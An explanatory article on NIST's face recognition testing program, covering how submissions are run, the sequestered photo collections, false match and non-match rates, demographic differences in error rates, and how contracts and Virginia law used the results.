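# NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test as a model for independent AI testing

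## How the test began and how it is run

The Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) is a program in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce, tests face recognition software written by other organizations. Any company, university or research institute in the world may submit an algorithm, free of charge. NIST runs it on a large set of photographs that the developer has never seen and publishes the error rates under the developer's name. The first FRVT took place in 2000. In 2023 NIST split the program into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE), both of which still run.

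Face recognition software typically finds the face in a photo, converts it into a string of numbers called a template, and compares two templates to produce a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system declares a match when the score reaches it. One-to-one verification checks whether two photos show the same person, as when an airport gate compares a traveler with a passport photo. One-to-many search compares one photo with a database of enrolled photos, called the gallery, to find out who the person is. A detective might use it to identify someone in a still from a shop camera.

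### From FERET to a permanent test

The program grew out of FERET (Face Recognition Technology), an Army-led research effort that began in 1993. When each laboratory tests algorithms on its own photos, it is hard to tell whether better results come from a better algorithm or easier photos. FERET's organizers therefore collected a shared image database and held common tests in 1994, 1995 and 1996. According to NIST, they aimed to measure progress in algorithm development and identify directions for future research.

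The first FRVT, in 2000, widened the audience from researchers to users. NIST tested products already on the market along with prototypes, so that federal and police agencies could judge where and how to deploy them. The tests still came in rounds. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Still Face Image and Video* (Grother, Quinn and Ngan, 2013) sets out the plan for the 2012–13 round, with classes of participation, numbered phases and dated milestones. Rounds were two to four years apart, according to Identity Week's *NIST to hold new round of face recognition algorithm evaluation*. A company that finished a better algorithm a month after the deadline had to wait for the next round, and in the meantime agencies had only old results to go by.

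NIST dropped the deadlines for its one-to-one verification test in February 2017. Developers could then submit algorithms whenever they were ready, and NIST would test them in order of arrival and post each result as soon as it was available. NIST had already run a fingerprint test, MINEX III, this way. Early on, Grother and Ngan (2017), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1*, plotted results for four algorithms from three developers, all on visa photos. By March 2026, developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the one-to-one test, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

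NIST added one-to-many search to the continuous program in February 2018, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). This involved more than adding a second track, because results for a search depend on how many people are in the gallery. NIST therefore had to test at roughly the scale of a national database, and its galleries have since reached 12 million people.

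In 2023, NIST split the test's tracks into two groups. *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), the program's home page, places identity questions under FRTE and image analysis under FATE, with the rules for taking part unchanged. Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations* lists one-to-one, one-to-many, a combined face and iris test and a demonstration with twins under FRTE. FATE covers age estimation, photo quality and two kinds of fraud: morphs, which blend two people's faces into one picture, and presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera an image or disguise meant to fool the system.

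NIST still does some testing in fixed rounds. Its *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) describes a video test with one submission window in spring and one in summer, and private report cards for developers after each.

### One submission, step by step

NIST's instructions for naming files use an imaginary developer called Acme. Its path through the test shows what the rules are for.

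Acme first signs a participation agreement. The version for one-to-many search, NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), rules out anonymous entries, and signatories accept that NIST will publish all results with the organization's name. Acme can withdraw without any public record of its entry only until NIST receives its software. If developers could withdraw after seeing a bad score, the published results would skew toward good scores.

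Acme's engineers then fit their software to a published interface, a list of C++ functions with fixed names, inputs and outputs. NIST's own test program calls these functions to make templates and compare them. Every algorithm in a track gets the same photos in the same form, which makes the results comparable. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) (Ongoing) Still Face 1:1 Verification* (Grother and Ngan, 2017) also set time limits of one second to make a template and five milliseconds to compare two, which at least 90% of operations had to meet on a single processor core. An algorithm also had to give the same output for the same input regardless of what it had processed before, so that it could not adjust itself to NIST's photos during the test.

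Before sending its software to NIST, Acme runs it on a validation package, a small set of images NIST provides, and records the output. NIST later repeats the run on its own machines and checks that the templates and scores are identical. If they differ, Acme may repair the software or ask NIST to go ahead anyway. This check helps prevent installation faults from being mistaken for poor accuracy. The validation images give Acme little help in preparing for the test, since they need not resemble the test images.

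Acme sends compiled code, encrypted and signed, without the source code that would reveal how it works. In the agreement, NIST also promises to use the software only for the agreed test and to pass it to no third party without written permission. These measures protect the developer's intellectual property, so companies that would never open their code to a government laboratory can take part. But without the source code, NIST can show that one algorithm makes more mistakes than another and has only limited means of finding out why.

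NIST validates each program, times it, runs the full evaluation, writes a report and publishes it, in that fixed order. Software that crashes or runs too slowly goes back to the developer. If software tries to contact a server, NIST will stop all tests for that organization, delete its test reports, and perhaps make the violation public, according to Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2019). A program with a network connection could send out the hidden photos or get outside help.

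Scripts generate the results, which NIST publishes on its website as a leaderboard and one report card per algorithm. NIST regenerates the comparison whenever a new algorithm completes the test. The main pages list only each developer's two most recent entries, and Grother and colleagues acknowledge that an older algorithm can disappear from those pages even if it was better.

Acme must now wait four calendar months before submitting to the same track again. The interval was 120 days when the test launched in 2017 and three months in the plan of that September. Grother and colleagues write that the wait is meant to save computing resources and to limit the rate at which developers can tune to the test data. Each published score reveals a little about the hidden photos. A developer with unlimited attempts could submit hundreds of variants and keep the one that best suited those photos, even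 if it was no better on others. Limiting developers to three attempts a year makes this slow but not impossible. A company that has submitted at every opportunity since 2017 could have had more than two dozen attempts by now.

In October 2026 Singal reported, in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, that new participants in the one-to-many test must now first reach a minimum level of accuracy in one-to-one verification. A likely motive is to save computing resources, since searching millions of photos uses a lot of them and NIST had already suspended one type of large-gallery test for that reason by the end of 2020. As a side effect, the weakest newcomers will no longer appear in the one-to-many results, so the published results will understate how widely the accuracy of existing software varies.

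### The hidden photos and the question of consent

The photos would be the hardest part of the test for anyone else to reproduce. They are sequestered, meaning NIST holds them and developers never see them, for either training or testing. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) used six collections for one-to-many search: frontal mugshots, profile mugshots, webcam pictures, photos like those in visa applications, photos from airport immigration lanes, and photos from kiosks for registered travelers. Other parts of the program have used selfies, photos "in the wild" and images of child exploitation.

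Keeping the test images secret makes the test harder to game and more realistic. A police force or border agency usually installs an algorithm as it comes, and the developer never sees the agency's photos. NIST therefore supplies no training images and forbids software to adapt to the images it receives. The rules were looser in the September 2017 plan, which still included a training function and allowed twelve hours for 6,000 images. Grother and colleagues note that the hidden-data rule may not reflect one situation, a cloud service in which the customer uploads its photos to the developer's computers.

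The people in these pictures applied for a visa, crossed a border or came into police custody, and the government later used their photos to test software, which benefits software companies among others. The objection is that nobody asked their permission. It is strongest where the person had little choice about being photographed. A person under arrest can hardly decline a mugshot, and a visa applicant can avoid the camera only by giving up the trip. The children in exploitation images could not have consented at all.

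Grother and colleagues report that NIST's Research Protections Office reviewed the one-to-many protocol and found that it was "not human subjects research" under the Common Rule, the federal regulation that protects people who take part in studies. The regulation's consent requirements therefore do not apply, but the finding does little to resolve the moral question of consent.

NIST has practical reasons why the collection has to be large and closed. Developers don't get access to the photos, and volunteers could hardly replace them, since the 2019 study of demographic differences alone used more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. NIST would also learn little about bad pictures from a kiosk by photographing volunteers in a studio. These are weaker reasons for not telling people that their photos might be in the collection.

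### Four error rates and a threshold

A one-to-one test yields two error rates, both of which depend on the threshold *T*. The false match rate (FMR) concerns pairs of photos of different people, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) concerns pairs of photos of the same person:

FMR(*T*) = different-person pairs scoring *T* or higher ÷ all different-person pairs

FNMR(*T*) = same-person pairs scoring below *T* ÷ all same-person pairs

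Suppose that a test has 100,000 different-person pairs and 1,000 same-person pairs, and that an algorithm scores them as follows (the counts are invented):

| Threshold | Different-person pairs at or above it | FMR | Same-person pairs below it | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.0001 | 60 | 0.06 |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 60 prevents 90 false matches but wrongly turns away 40 more people. Every row uses the same algorithm, and only the operator's choice of threshold differs. The operator of a bank vault may reasonably choose a different row from the operator of a gym entrance.

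Because of this trade-off, a single "accuracy" figure is not very informative. The trade-off also complicates comparison, because each developer invents its own scale for scores. In the June talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) showed the scores that several algorithms gave to two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Idemia's algorithm returned 6803.72 and Paravision's 0.4118, but both were strong matches, with scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. NIST therefore sets each algorithm's threshold to produce the same FMR, then compares the FNMRs. The default FMR in the current one-to-one test is one in a million.

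Measuring such a low rate requires many comparisons. In the first report of the continuous test, Grother and Ngan had on the order of 100,000 visa photos, which gave about 10 billion different-person pairs but only some 10,000 same-person pairs. They paired different people without regard to sex or age, so many pairs were easy to tell apart. The FMR among people who resemble each other can therefore be much higher than the overall FMR.

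A one-to-many test needs its own pair of rates, for searches instead of comparisons. In the notation of Grother and colleagues, *N* is the number of people in the gallery and *R* the number of candidates that someone examines. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) and the false negative identification rate (FNIR) are:

FPIR(*N*, *T*) = searches for people not in the gallery that return anyone at *T* or higher ÷ all searches for people not in the gallery

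FNIR(*N*, *R*, *T*) = searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them among the top *R* candidates at *T* or higher ÷ all searches for people in the gallery

Suppose NIST runs 1,000 searches for people who are in the gallery and 1,000 for people who are not. With the threshold set at 50, the algorithm returns a false hit for 40 of the people who are not in the gallery and misses 30 of those who are, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 0.04 and the false negative identification rate (FNIR) is 0.03. Raising the threshold to 60 might reduce the false hits to 5 and increase the misses to 80, for an FPIR of 0.005 and an FNIR of 0.08.

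Police investigators often set the threshold to zero and have a person review the list. Every search then returns candidates, right or wrong, so FPIR is always 1 and the reviewer must reject the false hits. Grother gave the example of a list of eight candidates with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. An investigator might examine all eight, while an automatic system with a threshold of 3.0 would return only the first.

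Searching a larger gallery is more likely to produce a false match because it involves more comparisons. If every comparison has a small, independent chance *f* of a false match, a search through *N* photos has a chance of about *N* × *f* of at least one, as long as that product is well below 1. Grother and colleagues used results from a real test to calculate *f*, the false match rate (FMR). They ran 331,201 searches for people not in a gallery of 12 million, which amounts to almost 4 trillion comparisons. A false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.0025 means 828 false positives, and hence an FMR of about one in 5 billion. At the one-in-a-million rate of the one-to-one test, each search would produce about twelve false matches on average. The conversion is approximate because some algorithms do not compare the photo with every entry separately.

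### What kind of test this is

Specialists distinguish three ways of testing a biometric system. A technology evaluation runs algorithms on stored images. In a scenario evaluation, volunteers use a whole system, including the camera, in a mock setting such as a replica airport gate. An operational evaluation measures a system in real use. FRVT and its successors are technology evaluations.

Much of the program's strength comes from its use of stored images, which let NIST give hundreds of algorithms exactly the same task, repeat it years later, and know the right answer in nearly every case. Errors are harder to measure at a real gate, where an impostor who gets through can go unnoticed. Standards for testing systems in operation are still being revised. Burt (2026), in *Input wanted on draft standard update for operational biometric systems testing*, reported a new working draft from the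 international subcommittee on biometrics, JTC 1/SC 37.

But testing on stored images leaves out much of the system. A gate that rejects a blurred picture of a traveler and takes another may perform better than its algorithm did at NIST, and a badly lit gate may perform worse. The test also leaves out the operator's choice of threshold and the skill of whoever reviews the candidate matches. The algorithm itself may also differ from the one a customer gets, since developers can submit prototypes they have never sold.

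NIST does not certify products based on these results, and it does not buy the products. Grother listed both points among the basic features of the benchmarks. No pass mark makes an algorithm fit for use, and the October 2026 rule sets a minimum standard only for entering a test. Companies may advertise their scores, but the participation agreement requires them to state that the results are not an endorsement by NIST. Under the agreement, NIST also has no duty to favor participants in future contracts. But a NIST evaluation is now expected or explicitly required for many public and private contracts, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*.

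## What the tests found about accuracy and demographic differences

### Accuracy over time

NIST found that the best one-to-many search software failed in 5% of searches in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018, a roughly twentyfold drop between 2014 and 2018. These figures count only misses, not false matches. The 2018 test covered 127 prototype algorithms from 39 companies and one university, and relied mainly on police mugshots. The main collection held 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people, and NIST describes the photos as reasonably well controlled.

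All the top algorithms in 2018 used convolutional neural networks, a kind of machine learning that picks up useful visual patterns from many example photos. Grother concluded that agencies would need to update their software. An agency that kept a 2014 system would keep missing about twenty times as many people as it had to.

Later gains look smaller because so few errors were left. In March 2025 an algorithm from the company Keyless put the right person first in 99.93% of searches but ranked only eleventh, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. The searches compared poor webcam pictures with 1.6 million good mugshots, with no minimum similarity score required for a match.

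A stricter threshold makes an algorithm fail more often to match two photos of the same person. In March 2026 Biometric Update reported that a one-to-one algorithm from Iris ID ranked just above the middle of the field. On border photos, with the threshold set for a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, its false non-match rate (FNMR) was 0.0108. An airport gate using that software at the same setting, with photos of similar quality, would turn away about one legitimate traveler in 93 on the first try.

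The top one-to-one algorithms are converging in accuracy (Singal, 2026, *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*), and the gaps in one-to-many search are narrowing too (Singal, 2026, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*). In February 2026, a search algorithm that QazSmartVision had submitted at the end of 2024 still had the lowest miss rate in several categories (Biometric Update, *STCon edges in among established facial recognition accuracy leaders in NIST 1:N*). By September, TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, had risen sharply on the one-to-many leaderboard (Singal, 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*).

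Good software still makes search errors, which NIST links to long gaps between photos, facial injuries and poor images. At least 10% of images in the 2018 test were of poor quality or showed someone who had aged considerably since the earlier photo. For these images, NIST found that the software often identified the right person but with a weak similarity score. An investigator reading a candidate list may still spot such a match, but an automatic system with a high threshold would miss it.

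Identical twins cause the opposite error. A search can return one twin in place of the other even at a high threshold, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (last updated December 2025). NIST (2022) reported on how well one-to-one algorithms tell twins apart. Children cause both kinds of error. Their faces change quickly, so border gates often exclude them or reject them more often than adults. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) that software also confuses two children more readily than two middle-aged adults.

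### The 2019 study of demographic differences

*Part 3* (NISTIR 8280) is NIST's main study of demographic differentials, or differences in error rates between demographic groups. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The photos came from four government collections: US mugshots, photos from applications for immigration benefits, visa photos, and pictures of travelers entering the United States. The first three collections mostly met photographic standards, but the border pictures did not because officers had little time and no studio.

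The mugshots came with a record of each person's race. The other photos came with only country of birth, so the researchers used only photos of people from 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where country of birth is a reasonable stand-in for race.

To measure false matches, NIST compared about 442,000 application photos with about as many photos of other people, which gave 195 billion pairs. It ran 126 one-to-one algorithms on these pairs, each at the threshold that gave a false match rate (FMR) of 0.00003 on mugshots. For one algorithm, from Imperial College London, the FMR for two people of the same sex and country of birth was 0.000046 for people born in Poland and 0.0024 for people born in Vietnam, about fifty times as high.

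Gaps of this size were common. This is the pattern that Grother and colleagues found across most algorithms, with exceptions in nearly every row:

| | False positives (one-to-one) | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Usual size of the gap | A factor of 10 to more than 100 | A factor below 3 |
| Region of birth | Highest for West African, East African and East Asian people, lowest for Eastern Europeans | On border photos, higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean |
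| Race, in US mugshots | Highest for American Indians, raised for African Americans and Asians | Higher for Asians and American Indians, lowest for Black people |
| Sex | 2 to 5 times as high for women | Often higher for women |
| Age | Raised for children and the elderly, lowest in middle age | Often higher for younger people |

Grother and colleagues declined to average these results over all algorithms, comparing this to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. An operator normally uses one algorithm and needs to know how that one behaves, so the researchers published more than 1,200 pages of charts.

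The regional pattern also depends on where the software was developed. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. NIST found that American algorithms had high false match rates for Asians, African Americans and native groups alike. East Asian faces are therefore not inherently harder for software to tell apart.

Photo quality affects the two kinds of error differently. With the good application photos, false negatives were so rare that the researchers could hardly measure differences between groups. False negatives were more common with the poorer border photos, especially for older people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Mugshots did not show this disadvantage for Black people, possibly because of how police take them. In the late 1990s, NIST developed a mugshot standard at the FBI's request that took both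 dark and light skin into account. But the large gaps in false positives appeared even with the best photos.

Critics have objected that the photos NIST uses are too high in quality to represent real use. The objection is fair for false negatives, which bad photos increase, but weaker for false positives, because better photos did not remove the demographic gaps. NIST acknowledges that poor photos may widen or narrow these gaps, depending on the algorithm.

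### How to compare groups

A false match rate for a group means little without the threshold. Suppose an algorithm tends to give group B higher scores than group A, both for two photos of one person and for photos of two people. The numbers here are invented:

| Group | Threshold | FMR | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| B | 50 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| B | 56 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

At a threshold of 50, someone in group B is ten times as likely as someone in group A to match a stranger and half as likely to be turned away. A researcher who fixes the FMR at 0.0001 for each group would use thresholds of 50 for A and 56 for B, compare the last column, and report no difference. But a real system has one threshold for everyone, because it usually cannot adjust the threshold to the person in the photo. Grother and colleagues criticize most academic studies for overlooking this.

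NIST sets algorithms to the same overall false match rate only when ranking them against each other. In the demographic analysis, it keeps one threshold per algorithm and lets the false match and false non-match rates vary from group to group.

The invented case resembles the results for US mugshots, where Black people had higher false positive rates and the lowest false negative rates. Researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology and their collaborators had found the same combination with four algorithms. Grother and colleagues caution that the false negative rates might be low because less time had passed between the photos.

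When the researchers compared only people of the same age group, sex and country, the FMR was more than ten times as high as for random pairs. These matched pairs better reflect the real risk, since someone who travels on a stolen passport would presumably choose one with a similar face.

Much of the public debate about bias in face recognition drew on two MIT studies that tested gender classification, not face recognition. Gender classification software assigns a single photo to a category, and the studies found poor accuracy for Black women. Face recognition compares two photos and has no built-in categories of people. An algorithm could therefore do well at one task and badly at the other, for example by misjudging a woman's gender but still matching her passport photo correctly. Grother and colleagues nonetheless considered the MIT work a useful warning that group membership can matter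 a great deal and that developers differ widely.

### How a small rate grows in a search

A false match rate of a few in 100,000 sounds harmless, but in a search its effect grows with the gallery. The simple estimate *N* × FMR holds only while the result is well below 1. More exactly, the chance of no false match in *N* independent comparisons is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is:

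FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^*N*

If a camera searched 10,000 passersby against a watchlist of 1,000 people, and none of the passersby were on it, a system with an FMR of 0.00003 would falsely flag about 300 of them, or 3%. For a group with an FMR ten times as high, 0.0003, it would falsely flag about 2,600, or 26%.

This calculation assumes that the visitors and the people on the watchlist belong to the same group. In a mixed gallery, the result depends on who is enrolled. NIST gives the example of a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, with an FMR of 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between women and men. The FPIR is then roughly 0.2 for women and 0.008 for men, so a woman is about 25 times as likely as a man to trigger a false match, even though women make up only a fifth of the gallery.

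The formula fails for algorithms that search an index of the gallery instead of every entry, and for those that adjust each score based on the rest of the gallery. Algorithms that adjust scores can lower them for a photo that resembles hundreds of enrolled people, because the resemblance is weak evidence that the photo shows any one of them. With both kinds of algorithm, the false positive rate may stay roughly flat as the gallery grows. One-to-one results cannot predict that rate, so testers have to run the searches to measure it.

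Grother and colleagues tested search algorithms on a database of 1.6 million FBI mugshots and, according to NIST, found higher rates of false positives for African American women. However, they could detect no false positive differential in the algorithms from Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and RealNetworks, whose false positive rates also barely changed with the number of photos searched. By many measures, the NEC algorithm was the most accurate they had evaluated. These exceptions show that developers need not sacrifice accuracy to reduce demographic differences, although a gap too small to detect in US mugshots could be larger in other populations.

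### Results since 2019

Buyers who want to compare products get little use from hundreds of pages of charts. NISTIR 8429, published in July 2022, sets out ways to condense the differences between groups into a single number. One measure divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. (The geometric mean of four numbers is the fourth root of their product.) Another is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality and which is zero when all groups have the same rate. An international standard from 2024 requires both.

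The choice of measure can greatly change how large a demographic difference appears. If four groups have false match rates of 1, 1, 1 and 100 in 100,000, the worst rate is 100 times the best, 32 times the geometric mean and only about 4 times the ordinary average. Sanon (2026) reported in *Certifying fairness in face recognition* that the company Fime and academic partners concluded from their own research that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias.

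NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists several measures for each one-to-one algorithm, including the ratio of the highest false match rate among demographic groups to the lowest. Each group is a combination of one of five regions of birth, one of five age bands and one of two sexes, and NIST pairs people only within the same group. Each algorithm's threshold gives an overall false match rate of 0.00003.

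For one algorithm from the developer Innovatrics, the FMR was more than 200 times higher for some demographic groups than for others. At one fixed threshold, NIST measured an FMR of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

NIST now publishes similar results for one-to-many search, using a gallery of about 350,000 people from four regions, in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. With one algorithm, the false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

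The gallery's makeup partly explains such figures. It holds 94,115 East Asian women and only 10,675 West African women, so an East Asian woman has many more chances to match the wrong person. NIST therefore also divides each group's FPIR by its number in the gallery to estimate the underlying FMR. By this estimate, one algorithm's rate for West African women was about 60 times its rate for Eastern European women, while another algorithm's was about 4 times as high. The estimate works only for software that compares the photo with every entry.

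Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the order of the leading one-to-one algorithms changed again in September 2026, while the demographic disparities persisted.

### Are the remaining errors too small to matter?

People in the industry often conclude that the best algorithms make so few mistakes that differences between groups have little practical effect. NIST recalls that one reaction to the 2019 study was "so what?", on the grounds that a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 is tiny.

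For false negatives, the figures largely support this reading. An algorithm that misses almost nobody cannot miss one group much more often than another in absolute terms. Grother and colleagues found false negative rates from below 0.5% to above 10%, depending on the algorithm, so replacing a poor algorithm could help more than any measure aimed at one group. Travelers can also usually try again if a gate wrongly rejects them.

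A high place in NIST's main one-to-one ranking means that an algorithm produces few false non-matches at a given overall false match rate (FMR), but its FMR can vary widely between groups. Innovatrics was among the developers with top-ten search algorithms in February 2026, according to Biometric Update, yet one of its one-to-one algorithms produced the FMR of 1 in 72. In NIST's search results, one algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 16 East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 Eastern European men to someone of the same group, at a threshold corresponding to a false positive rate of 1 in 500.

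Whether such gaps do harm depends on how face recognition is used. Nearly everyone at an aircraft gate is a legitimate passenger, so few people could cause a false match. When a camera checks a crowd against a watchlist, most people are not on the list, so many more could be falsely matched. NIST describes a casino that looks for 500 known cheats among 10,000 visitors a day. At an FMR of one in a million, the casino should expect about five false alerts a day. If the visitors and cheats belonged to a group with an FMR 100 times as high, it would get nearly 500 a day.

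An operator may not expect false positives to be more common in some groups than in others. Developers often recommend a threshold based on their own trials, and the people in those trials may differ from the people in front of the camera. NIST advises setting the threshold for the group with the most false positives. This limits false matches for everyone but causes more missed matches, which is less of a problem with an accurate algorithm. It has no effect on police searches that don't use a threshold.

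The industry's interpretation is therefore correct for some algorithms, including the 2019 search algorithms that performed similarly across demographic groups, but not for accurate algorithms in general. Buyers have to check the specific algorithm they are considering.

### What causes the differences

Bad photography explains part of the gap in false negatives. NIST points out that underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people and overexposed pictures of fair-skinned people lose detail. A camera at a fixed height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. Better lighting and cameras can reduce these errors without changing the algorithm.

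The causes of false positives are less certain. In 2019 Grother and colleagues did not try to explain the differences or relate them to skin tone. They noted that a developer's location probably indicates which faces are in its training photos, which would explain the Chinese results. Grother called those results "an encouraging sign" that more diverse training data might help. By December 2025 NIST was more definite and attributed the gaps to training data that lack diversity and to training that does not aim for equal false positive rates.

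The evidence for the first explanation is still indirect, because NIST tests finished software and does not train any. A direct test would train the same algorithm on different mixes of faces and compare the results. The explanation also does not readily explain the difference between men and women. The regional pattern reversed in some Chinese algorithms, but women had more false positives than men across most algorithms and collections, wherever the developer was based.

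The second explanation is developers' incentives, to which NIST's own test may have contributed. Grother and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that developers entered mainly to lower their overall false negative rates, although NIST had been giving them demographic results since 2017. They planned to change how they reported accuracy to push developers toward equal false positive rates. NIST now lists demographic results alongside accuracy and reports that some developers have addressed the demographic differences since 2019.

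## How buyers and lawmakers used the results, and what field studies add

### Contracts, customers and a proposed ban

A good ranking in NIST's test can help a company win contracts. In 2018 the US State Department chose software from the French company Idemia to screen passport applications and cited its accuracy in the test, according to Biometric Update's *Little overlap between NIST facial recognition testing leaders and U.S. government providers*. The department compared Idemia only with developers from outside Russia and China, so accuracy was not its only concern. An executive at NEC's American arm said that federal agencies always check with NIST before they buy. The American start-up Ever AI reported a steady stream of new customers after it ranked well. Apart from the State Department's explanation, this evidence comes from companies with an interest in promoting their good scores.

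Companies could also sell face recognition without a NIST score. Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM skipped the 2018 test, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, although Amazon and IBM were selling face recognition to local police. Amazon said it could not separate the software from its cloud platform, and NIST accepts only programs that run without a network connection. Microsoft, which had done well in the test, called for a law requiring all face recognition companies to open their services to outside testing for accuracy and unfair bias. The law would have put the most pressure on the rivals that had skipped the test.

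Chinese developers advertised their results too, and some American politicians objected. In 2019 Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii drafted a bill to bar companies from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries that persistently violate human rights from the test. According to the South China Morning Post's *How the US plans to crack down on Chinese facial recognition tech*, Schatz had sent the draft to NIST for comment but had not yet introduced it in Congress. Chinese companies kept entering. Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report* shows that they held seven of the top ten places in one-to-one verification in August 2020. NIST still accepts entries from anywhere in the world.

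A ban would have stopped surveillance companies from using a US government test as marketing. But buyers would have been unable to use the test to compare products with some of the most accurate software, and NIST would have lost the results from Chinese algorithms that suggest training data is a cause of demographic differences.

### Virginia's accuracy requirement

Virginia was the first state to require a NIST evaluation of police face recognition software, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). The Virginia General Assembly's *VA SB741* (2022) set this requirement and allowed police to use face recognition for listed purposes, such as identifying a suspect or a missing person.

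The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* gives the exact terms for campus police, and the same terms applied to local and state police. The state's purchasing office could approve only technology that NIST had evaluated "as part of the Face Recognition Vendor Test". The algorithm needed "an accuracy score of at least 98 percent true positives" on "one or more datasets relevant to the application" in a NIST report. It also had to show "minimal performance variations across demographics associated with race, skin tone, ethnicity, or gender". Vendors had to supply NIST results every year to confirm that they still complied.

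An algorithm with 98% true positives misses 2% of the people it should find, ten times the share that the best search software missed in 2018. The requirement therefore excluded weak software but did little to separate good software from very good software. It also set no limit on false positives and did not define "minimal" with a number.

Gerchick and Cagle of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argue that a rule of this kind can mislead lawmakers. They cite an algorithm called NEC-2, which scored above 98% in some NIST tests but had a false positive rate more than three times as high for Black men as for white men at various thresholds. Grother and colleagues could detect no such gap in another NEC algorithm. Both could pass a 98% test, so the score would not help a police department choose between them. Gerchick and Cagle also note a far larger gap in the one-to-one test, where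 one algorithm's false match rate for West African women over 65 was 3,000 times its rate for Eastern European men aged 20 to 35.

They also object that NIST can count a search as successful if the right person appears anywhere on a list of candidates, even though an officer might pick someone else. Virginia largely avoided this problem because the Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) counted only the top-ranked candidate in a search. But it set the threshold to zero, so false positives had no effect on the score. To qualify, an algorithm had to score 98% on at least three photo collections in the one-to-many test or on at least five in the one-to-one test. A developer could qualify on one-to-one results alone, although detectives with an unknown face need a one-to-many search.

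The directive's approved list includes two algorithms from Innovatrics. An Innovatrics algorithm had widely varying false match rates in NIST's demographic results, though it may not be one of the two on the list. The directive repeats the requirement for minimal demographic variation but sets no limit.

It was also hard to tell whether the police had the algorithm that NIST had tested, because developers can submit prototypes and vendors change their products after a sale. The Virginia State Police (2024) reported that their system used an algorithm from Rank One Computing and that routine maintenance updated it automatically. Their report described NIST's test as periodic quality assurance and linked to the one-to-one results. But NIST tests the copy a developer sends it, not the system a police force has installed. The purchasing office told police to ask the vendor to confirm that their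 algorithm was the one that had met the requirement, so police had to rely on the vendor's word.

Virginia's experience provides almost no evidence on whether the rule prevented errors, because police hardly used the technology. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no police department had reported using it in 2023 or 2024. In a follow-up survey, three of 154 departments said they had used it. The State Police reported no use from 2022 to 2024 and gave up their system in March 2024.

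The requirement has since lapsed. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) lists the 2022 act among laws expiring that year, and the accuracy provisions ran only until July 1. The replacement rule for campus police forbids them to buy or deploy face recognition unless a statute expressly allows it, and does not mention NIST.

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the Facial Recognition Act in the House in July 2025. The bill would expand NIST's role by directing it to create testing, standards and training for police use of face recognition, with $5 million a year for the work, according to congress.wiki's *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (2025). The page records no progress after the day of introduction.

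### Did the test improve the technology?

Accuracy improved greatly while NIST was testing, and the test may have contributed. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* attributes part of the progress since the 2000s to government work on shared datasets and benchmarks, particularly NIST's. Grother told the IAPP that developers generally don't know how their algorithms compare with their competitors'. A public ranking shows them, and they have a reason to improve their position because they want to attract customers.

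But developers adopted deep neural networks in the same years. The miss rate of the best search software barely fell from 2010 to 2014, even though NIST was already publishing results, so testing alone was evidently not enough. The rate fell twentyfold over the next four years, as developers switched to neural networks. NIST also began continuous testing in that period, and testing may have hastened the switch by showing how far the older methods had fallen behind.

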